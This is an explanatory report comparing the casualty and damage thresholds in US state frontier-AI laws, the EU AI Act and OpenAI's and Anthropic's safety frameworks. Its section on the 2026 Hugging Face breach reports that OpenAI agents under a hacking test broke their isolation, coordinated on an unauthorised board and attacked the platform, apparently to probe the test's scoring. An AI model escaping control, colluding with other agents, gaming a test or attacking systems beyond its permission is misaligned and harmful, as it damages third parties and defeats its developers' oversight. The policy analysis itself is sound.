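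The reporting requirement also became narrower. The 2025 version counted the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if it was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law uses California's four categories, so a theft counts under the clause on stolen weights only after someone has died or been injured. New York kept a shorter deadline than California, requiring developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and, from 2028, can recommend changes each year to any part of it, including the harm figure.

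### Illinois and the federal government

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The engrossed text, the version a chamber has approved, defines catastrophic risk the same way California does: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The enacted law closely tracks the other two states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

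Illinois added a requirement that large developers commission an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. Under the engrossed text, the auditor reports on the company's internal controls and on whether it substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. The company still sets the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its framework without judging whether a one in ten chance of 60 deaths was too high.

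A separate Illinois bill used a harm figure to limit developers' liability rather than to impose duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damages. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had already produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Oddly, the shield could have covered a company whose model helped to kill 160 people but not one whose model helped to kill 60. Lowering the figure in a law that imposes duties protects more people, but lowering it in a law that grants immunity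 protects the developer in more cases.

The states have left room for federal rules to replace parts of their own. California and New York can let developers meet their duty to report incidents by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Congress was struggling to settle on federal standards when Hochul signed the bill, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. A federal statute with its own harm figure could replace the one that all three states share.

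### The EU's definition without a death toll

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a threshold for deaths or financial damage. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from how widely people use the models, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A model that helped rig an election without hurting anyone could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, though it would fall outside SB 53.

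The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not California's. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also place models below the threshold in the category.

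Developers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate and secure the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

The threshold for reporting is also much lower than the American laws' threshold for catastrophic risk, because a single death can count as a serious incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has ten days to report a death in which its model may have been directly or indirectly involved. The three deaths from the homemade pathogen would qualify, and no one would need to show that a larger risk had materialised.

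### How the Code of Practice handles acceptable risk

The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta said that month that it would not sign, so it had to show compliance by other means. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

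For each risk, a signatory first defines tiers of model capability, which may also include estimates of risk, such as a probability of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can currently do, so that the signatory has already decided where the next level begins. It then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. When it applies this method to a model, it adds a safety margin to allow for errors in testing and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It goes ahead with developing or releasing the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must first add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

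For the pathogen model, a developer might set one tier at "gives minor help to experts" and the next at "lets a novice make a known threat". It could decide that a model at the second tier is acceptable only if its filters block nearly all dangerous requests, and require a higher success rate in testing than it thinks necessary. The Code allows the developer to estimate how many people might die and how likely that is, but the developer can complete the whole procedure using only descriptions of capability.

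OpenAI, one of the signatories, sets three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework. A model at the second cyber tier removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The third cyber tier closely matches the abilities that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and prompting may reveal more. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as if it has. It then records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion.

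The procedure is less developed for the other risks. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for those on AI self-improvement. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but the EU requires it to cover manipulation because the EU's list of risks does not depend on a death toll.

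The Code is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because signatories promise not to proceed if they find a risk unacceptable. But each signatory decides what "acceptable" means, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore set different tiers and margins and reach opposite decisions while both following the procedure.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | People dead or seriously injured | Money | Release of a model that poses the risk | Maximum penalty |
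|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Allowed, subject to the developer's framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
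| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Allowed, subject to the developer's framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Allowed, subject to the developer's framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | None | None | Code signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

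### Two documents, two definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to these rules by keeping their own safety policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. It uses the term "systemic risk" for both California's legal concept and the EU's. As a result, California's figure now appears in a document written partly for European regulators, whose own law has no figure.

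OpenAI's definition mentions more than 50 "fatalities", while California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the statutory figure but not OpenAI's. This may make little difference in practice, since OpenAI gives the figure as an example of the risks it includes and states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

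Even on the lowest possible reading of OpenAI's policy, its threshold is far higher than the one in California's law. If "thousands" of people in the Preparedness Framework can mean as few as 1,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars as little as $100 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 20 times the legal one in deaths and 100 times in money. If the plurals mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, both multiples double. The White House estimated that NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. If a model carried out an attack that destroyed that much property without human oversight, the harm would be ten times California's threshold and at most a tenth of OpenAI's.

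The same calculation cannot be done for Anthropic, because it defines catastrophic risk in words and leaves the statutory thresholds to separate compliance documents. The severity of its examples suggests that the gap is at least as large.

OpenAI keeps two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, and this affects what a regulator can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. California's attorney general would have a harder case if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, though a materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk could still be a violation. In February 2026, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following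 its framework.

The split also affects whether a company has to justify a change publicly. If OpenAI raised the figure in its legal framework from 50 deaths to 500, it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and the statutory definition would still use 50. The duty to justify changes covers the legal framework, so OpenAI could probably raise "thousands" to "tens of thousands" in the Preparedness Framework without giving a reason.

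## What counts toward a threshold: cause, incident, injury and damage

SB 53's figure of more than 50 people applies only to harms that meet the rest of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose terrorists used a model to plan the hijacking of several airliners and killed 3,000 people. The risk of such an attack would fall outside the definition because the terrorists would not have used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model would neither have acted without supervision nor escaped anyone's control. Other definitions also have conditions on how a model contributes, what counts as one event and which losses count, and these can matter as much as the number.

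### How much the model has to contribute

Anthropic's 2023 definition covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it. Anthropic contrasted direct damage with "broader societal processes", so "directly" seems to exclude effects such as a gradual loss of trust in institutions. The definition must still include harm done by people using the model, because the same policy treats deliberate misuse as one of two main sources of catastrophic risk.

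SB 53 has a weaker test. A developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so other causes can matter just as much, and the harm might have happened anyway. The word "storage" covers a developer whose poor security lets thieves take a model's weights and use the model to make a weapon. The legislature did not define "materially".

OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not specify what part a model must play in causing it. OpenAI considers cause in its "net new" criterion, one of five it uses to decide which capabilities to track most closely. An outcome is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI applies this criterion in advance to types of attack, rather than to particular attacks after they happen.

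A hypothetical case shows the differences. Four people set out to make a known pathogen. They manage every stage except one, where they fail for months. One of them describes the problem to a model, which finds the mistake. They finish the pathogen and release it, and 3,000 people die. That death toll exceeds all of the published figures.

Under Anthropic's 2023 definition, the answer depends on whether the team would have succeeded without the model. Suppose the team had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding alone and a 60 per cent chance with the model's help. If the model never spoils an attempt that would have worked anyway, it makes the difference in 40 of every 60 successful attacks, and the other 20 outbreaks would have happened without it. After a real outbreak, investigators would struggle to tell whether the model had made the difference.

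Under SB 53, the model could count in all 60, provided that its help was expert-level and a court accepted that solving one step was a material contribution. A court probably would accept this, since the finished stages were useless without the missing one, although the developer could argue that the team did nearly all the work. A developer estimating the risk in advance would therefore get a figure 50% higher under SB 53 than under Anthropic's old definition, for the same model and attackers.

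Under OpenAI's criterion, the outcome is net new if the four people are beginners who could not have made the pathogen with the tools of 2021. It is not net new if they are experienced virologists, because a similar team could have made the pathogen in 2021, even if this one was stuck until it used the model. OpenAI tracks biology in either case, but its High threshold makes the same distinction and concerns help to novices.

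### What the attackers could have used instead

To judge whether a model made a difference, a developer has to decide what the attackers would have had without it. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A model that repeats dangerous information from a textbook therefore does not create a catastrophic risk under the statute.

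The model in the pathogen case would be harder to exempt because it diagnosed the team's particular mistake, and that diagnosis was not publicly available. A plan that a model assembles from ten published papers is an intermediate case, because its facts are public but the plan is not. The exemption covers only information, so it would not apply if a developer's model ordered the materials or ran the laboratory equipment.

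OpenAI's baseline for novices is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic now uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Help at GPT-4's level therefore counts as new under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's, though the two baselines apply to different kinds of attackers. Because both dates are fixed, neither company can discount its model's contribution just because help has since become easier to find. California's baseline changes over time, so its exemption covers more each time someone publishes a better manual.

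If five companies each sold a model that could fix the failed step, the outbreak would have occurred even if any one of those models had been unavailable, so on a literal reading of Anthropic's 2023 definition no model would have caused it. Anthropic addressed this in a footnote, which let it relax its safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information spread, but not because rival language models offered the same help, since that would invite a "race to the bottom". SB 53 has a similar effect, because another foundation model does not count as a public source. The statute is less clear about a model's answer posted on a public forum, since the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model.

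### Which acts count

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks applies only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to write malware and directed the model at every stage, the attack would fall outside that clause even if it did $5 billion of damage.

The clause on weapons has no such condition, but it requires both "expert-level assistance" and a weapon. A model that gave undergraduate-level help might not qualify, even if that was all the attackers needed. If researchers used a model to modify a virus for a vaccine study and the virus leaked from their laboratory, it could cause a pandemic without anyone having made a weapon. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader on this point, since it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents".

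The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If an American military unit lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 200 people, those deaths would not count toward the threshold.

Anthropic has proposed a similar list for federal law. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the company has been pitching draft legislation that would let the government block a frontier model only if a grave harm was both foreseeable and imminent. The bill uses the same figures as California's law and recognises harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that get out of their developers' control. SB 53's definition does not require harm to be imminent, and adding that requirement could exclude many risks. For example, a model that gave a terrorist group the knowledge for an attack two years away would pose a foreseeable risk,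 but perhaps not an imminent one.

### What counts as a single incident

California's SB 53 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both apply their figures to harm from a single incident. SB 53 does not define "incident", which makes it unclear how to count fraud. The statute lists "theft by false pretense" among the crimes that count, but fraud usually consists of many separate thefts. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and cheats 20,000 people out of $100,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice SB 53's figure. A court could treat the scheme as one incident because one model carried it out, or as 20,000 incidents that each fall far below the figure.

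The case is harder when separate users cause the deaths. If 60 people over a year each got a model's help in making a poison gas, and each killed one person, the total deaths would exceed the threshold, but no single killing would. The statute refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which suggests 60 separate incidents here, though one could argue that the incident was the developer's decision to release the model without adequate filters.

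Deaths spread over time can still count if they arise from one incident, such as a single release of a pathogen that kills people for 18 months. The clause excludes harms with many separate origins.

After the September 11 attacks, Larry Silverstein, who held the lease on the World Trade Center, and his insurers disagreed over a similar word. His insurance covered about $3.5 billion per "occurrence", and he argued that two aircraft made two occurrences. Nobody disputed what had happened, but more than a billion dollars depended on how it was counted. In 2004 one jury found a single occurrence under the wording that applied to most of the insurers in its trial, and another jury found two for a different group.

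OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so in principle many small losses could together reach its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. But it tracks a capability only if the harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which excludes some accumulated losses. A wave of frauds that banks could stop within a month would probably not qualify, whatever the total. Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to "events of this magnitude", which suggests a single event but doesn't require one.

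### Injury and damage

SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework count severe injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's 2023 example mention only deaths. The difference is greatest for chemical weapons, which can injure far more people than they kill. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, and thousands more went to hospital, most with milder symptoms. If a model had given the cult expert-level help, the attack would probably have exceeded SB 53's threshold for deaths and injuries, but it would have been well below the 50 deaths in the Frontier Governance Framework and far below the thousands of deaths or severe injuries in the Preparedness Framework.

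Neither company nor legislature defined how bad an injury has to be. SB 53 refers to "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in its list of reportable incidents, and "serious physical injury" in its 24-hour reporting rule. Because the legislature wrote "physical" in the 24-hour rule but not in the definition of catastrophic risk, a lawyer could argue that lasting psychiatric harm counts toward the definition's figure of 50. Under that reading, an incident in which a model terrorised people without physically harming them could count as hundreds of injuries instead of none.

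For financial harm, the main distinction is between damage to property and losses to the economy as a whole. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as tangible or intangible. This includes software and data as well as buildings, so a model that wiped a bank's records would damage property even if it caused no physical damage. It is less clear that a factory's lost sales count, since the factory still has its machines and never owned the sales. OpenAI's compliance document covers "property damages or losses", which could mean losses of property or losses of any kind.

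The Preparedness Framework's "economic damage" plainly includes lost output, and it may be too broad. On 27 January 2025, investors alarmed by a cheap and capable Chinese model from DeepSeek cut the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia by almost $600 billion. An AI model set off this loss, which is within "hundreds of billions of dollars", but hardly anyone would call a fall in one company's share price a severe harm in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI has not published a rule for distinguishing such losses from severe harm.

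Casualties and money are also separate tests, and no definition adds them together. An attack that killed or seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds, although most people would think it worse than one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody. PYMNTS made a similar point about Anthropic's draft bill, under which a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not be enough for the government to step in.

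### Five real events under the definitions

Real events show how the clauses combine. The cost estimates below are of different kinds. For September 11, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted destroyed property, cleanup and lost earnings in New York City up to June 2002. The White House's figure for the NotPetya malware was a worldwide total. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. For COVID-19, the International Monetary Fund forecast in January 2022 how much output the world would lose by the end of 2024.

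The table assumes a frontier model made a similar event possible. No court, regulator or company has ruled on these cases, so the answers come from applying the published wording and are open to dispute.

| Event | Deaths and cost | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 deaths, excluding the hijackers; $33–36 billion | Yes, on deaths | Unclear | Yes, on deaths | Yes, on deaths | Only if the model acted without human oversight or escaped control |
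| NotPetya, 2017 | No confirmed deaths; about $10 billion | No | Probably not | No | Yes, on money | Only if the model acted without human oversight or escaped control |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No confirmed deaths; about $5.4 billion | No | Probably not | No | Depends on whether "losses" includes lost business | Probably not |
| COVID-19 | About 7 million reported deaths, about 15 million estimated for 2020–21; about $13.8 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for a weapon; probably not for a laboratory accident |
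| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No reported deaths; no official cost estimate | No | Probably not | No | Not on known damage | Right kind of conduct, but not on known damage |

What counts toward a threshold is least certain under Anthropic's current wording, because that wording has no figure and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

NotPetya shows how much the clause on oversight matters. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack. If officers had used a model to write the code and then launched it themselves, they would have supervised the attack, and the clause would not apply. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine, its apparent target, but that would not count as a frontier model evading control. The property clause would be easier to meet. Some of the $10 billion was lost business, but wiped computers and data would need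 to account for only a little over a tenth of the total.

The CrowdStrike outage would fail to meet SB 53's definition for other reasons. If a model had written the faulty update, the cause would have been a mistake that its developers failed to catch, not a cyberattack, theft or escape. Most of the affected computers worked again once technicians had removed the faulty file, so airlines and hospitals lost mainly time and revenue rather than property. An outage ten times as costly might still not meet the definition.

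### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the only event in the table that frontier AI models caused. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the platform during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

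Cause is easy to establish here. No human attacker chose the target, so the breach fits Anthropic's phrase "directly caused by an AI model" better than any case of misuse does. It also fits two of SB 53's three kinds of conduct, because it was both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The law covers a model's development as well as its release, so it applies even though the agents were still being tested.

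The breach falls short of the threshold because the harm was too small. OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but money that a company spends on its own precautions is not damage to property. Nothing OpenAI announced in August suggested losses close to $1 billion. The breach still had large effects inside the company. In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately paused any frontier model run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then cleared the workloads one at a time. Later, citing the breach and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

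A small harm can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since SB 53 defines that risk by what could foreseeably happen. If 700 agents can cooperate to break into one company for a test score, a developer has to consider what they might do to a hospital network or a payment system. It is much less clear whether California's reporting duty applied. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone was hurt, and nobody is known to have been. That leaves the category for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, which excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception rather than just exploiting a gap in their isolation, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher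 catastrophic risk.

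## Where the figures came from

The documents that contain these figures seldom explain them. OpenAI has said why it wanted a high bar, but not how it arrived at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. California has a more detailed record because legislative staff write an analysis of a bill before each committee hearing, but that record includes no reason for the change from 100 victims to 50.

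### What developers have said

OpenAI's only stated reason, given in a footnote to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, is that the most serious risks should get attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of that version, promised a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most".

This is a reason to have a threshold, but it would support almost any threshold, and OpenAI could have kept the same footnote if it had chosen 300 deaths or 50,000. Suppose a safety team has 1,010 hours to divide between two equally likely disasters, one that would kill 5,000 people and one that would kill 50. Dividing the hours in proportion to magnitude would give the first 1,000 hours and the second 10, but it would not determine how many deaths make a disaster severe.

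OpenAI does not credit anyone with the figures, though it names sources for other parts of its policy. It decides which capabilities to track using its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves the scenarios of harm. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for tracking a capability, and that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy.

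Anthropic may still be the source. Its 2023 policy paired the same two amounts in an example, with no calculation behind them. That was three months before OpenAI's beta framework used the dollar figure and 19 months before version 2 added "thousands". OpenAI lists its peers' updated frameworks among the things that informed version 2, so borrowing is plausible. But two companies looking for round numbers that mean "very large" could also have chosen the same amounts independently. Meta set no minimum number of victims, so there is no figure to trace.

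OpenAI's lower threshold, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, is much easier to trace. The compliance document it appears in defines systemic risk partly as "foreseeable and material risks" from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. OpenAI took this wording almost word for word from SB 53, so the explanation for the 50-death figure has to come from California.

### How California arrived at 50

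The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June of that year, shows the proposed changes to California's first bill, SB 1047. At first, the bill's clause on cyberattacks covered only attacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The committee's amendments added "mass casualties". An attack that shut down hospitals and killed 200 patients, at a cost of $50 million, would have been covered only after the change.

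The committee's account of the amendments gives no reason for $500 million, although the committee explained several other numbers in detail. It argued, for example, that the amount of extra training needed to make someone the new legal developer of a model was probably too high, because far less training can change how a model behaves. Nobody could have derived the $500 million figure from experience, since the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Newsom did not dispute the figure in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

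SB 53 originally set its threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, defended this as a high threshold that would capture "only the most dire situations". Thirteen pages later, the same document replaces 100 with 50. The change appears in the text of the bill, without comment, under the heading "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

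The silence is odd because the committee carefully discussed its other changes, including audits, disclosure of capability thresholds, faster reporting of emergencies and a new revenue test. It even cited a precedent for the revenue test, noting that Anthropic had recently referred to the same $100 million in its own proposal for transparency rules. Depending on the risk, halving the number of victims expanded the law's coverage by more or less than the revenue test reduced it, but staff defended only the revenue test.

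By September the sentence about the most dire situations was gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis with the same title, was prepared for a hearing on 11 September. It lists the changes legislators had made since the first analysis to meet opponents' objections. They had raised the revenue test to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the audits. The list doesn't include the lower casualty figure, which makes sense because that change widened the bill and no opponent would have asked for it. Neither analysis records who requested it.

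A change that California's staff filed under cleanup now sits in the laws of three states and in OpenAI's compliance document.

### What the experts and the industry argued about

Governor Newsom's expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published its report in June 2025. It advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, that is, whether AI models create dangers beyond those society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this advice and wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end".

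The advice supports the parts of the definition about what a model does, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, but it has no bearing on the size of the harm. A model that helped someone kill eight people with a homemade poison, when a search engine could not have, would add marginal risk, and so would one that helped kill 8,000. The experts also wanted lawmakers to be able to update numerical thresholds as technology changed, but they were discussing which models and companies a law should cover, not the harm figure.

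Trade associations criticized the definition without proposing a different number. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, called it vague and overreaching. In comments the committee printed, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the definition covered dangers that already existed, because criminals can use any computer to launch a ransomware attack that causes deaths and large losses. They also objected that it covered harm from a "scheme" or "course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

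Legislators responded to much of this by narrowing the conduct that counts. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. They also removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" and added that a fall in share value is not damage to property, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in September. The July draft would have covered a costly ransomware attack directed by a human gang, but the law as passed does not. The definition may therefore cover fewer events than before, even though the casualty threshold fell by half.

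Supporters did not debate the number either. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic described the target as risks that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

### How official disaster scales compare

Governments and scholars were sorting disasters by size long before the first frontier safety framework. California's analyses do not refer to any of the scales below, so the scales are useful for comparison but not as evidence of influence.

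The closest match in form is the UK's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of possible emergencies. It rates impact on five levels, using deaths and economic cost among other measures. The middle level, "moderate", covers 41 to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The top level starts above 1,000 deaths and at tens of billions of pounds. Both parts of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk fall in the moderate level, since $1 billion is less than £1 billion at any recent exchange rate. OpenAI's figures fall in the top level even on the lowest reading.

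American emergency law avoids numbers. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress defined a catastrophic incident as one with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage" or disruption that severely affects the population, the economy or the government, among other things. This definition gives officials freedom to act in a crisis, but a company could not easily use it to decide, a year in advance, which risks to write about.

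The US federal terrorism insurance programme, set up after the September 11 attacks, uses loss thresholds to determine when public money is due. The Treasury cannot certify an act of terrorism unless insured losses exceed $5 million, and the government shares the cost only if the industry's losses from certified acts pass $200 million in a year. These amounts are far below $1 billion, and the programme has no threshold for deaths. It exists to keep insurers solvent, and an attack that killed 200 people in a public square might cost them less than one that burned down an office tower.

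At the other extreme, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested a rough scale in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too small to count as a global catastrophe, and one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would count. OpenAI's death threshold, on its lowest reading, is a ten-thousandth of that 10 million. An outbreak that killed 5,000 people would be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition but too small to be a global catastrophe on the book's scale.

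### The implied price of a death

Each pair of figures implies a ratio of money to lives, which is easy to calculate and easy to misread.

| Pair | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, lowest reading | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| SB 53 as passed, and the laws modelled on it | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| SB 53 in early July 2025; New York's 2025 text; xAI's draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
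| UK National Risk Register, start of the top level | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |

OpenAI's ratio is imprecise because it is based on the terms "thousands" and "hundreds of billions." If these meant 5,000 people and $200 billion, the ratio would fall to $40 million per person.

The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation set it at $13.7 million for 2024. The figure reflects how much people pay to reduce small risks or accept for taking them, such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

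At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths, which lies between California's two casualty figures. OpenAI's $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths, seven times the 1,000 it gives as the alternative threshold. If OpenAI meant its two figures to be equivalent, it would be putting a very high price on a life.

A threshold with "or" in it is two separate tests, so its figures need not be an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. Each test mostly catches a different kind of disaster. COVID-19 cost roughly $1 million in lost output for each estimated death in its first two years, and the September 11 attacks cost New York City about $12 million per victim. In such events, the death toll reaches OpenAI's threshold long before the losses do. The money test would catch something like the NotPetya malware, which caused billions of dollars in damage with no confirmed deaths.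 An author could set each figure at the point where that kind of harm becomes extraordinary, without believing that 1,000 deaths and $100 billion are equally bad.

The exchange-rate reading fails badly for SB 53, which counts serious injuries alongside deaths. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at about a tenth of a death. Dividing $1 billion by 51 serious injuries gives nearly $20 million per injury, about 14 times the department's value, and no legislator argued for valuing injuries that highly.

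OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is so high relative to its threshold for deaths that a purely economic disaster has to be enormous to count as severe. If OpenAI had kept 1,000 deaths and set the economic threshold at the official dollar equivalent, that threshold would be $13.7 billion, not far above the damage from NotPetya.

### The case that the bar is too high

If the past is a guide, a threshold of thousands of deaths leaves out most of the disasters that a dangerous model is likely to cause. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch studied terrorist attacks since 1968 and found in 2007 that the chance of an attack killing more than *x* people falls roughly in proportion to *x*^−1.38. If that pattern held for AI-assisted attacks, there would be about 160 attacks with more than 50 deaths for each one with more than 2,000. About three-quarters of the deaths in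 attacks above California's threshold would come from attacks below OpenAI's.

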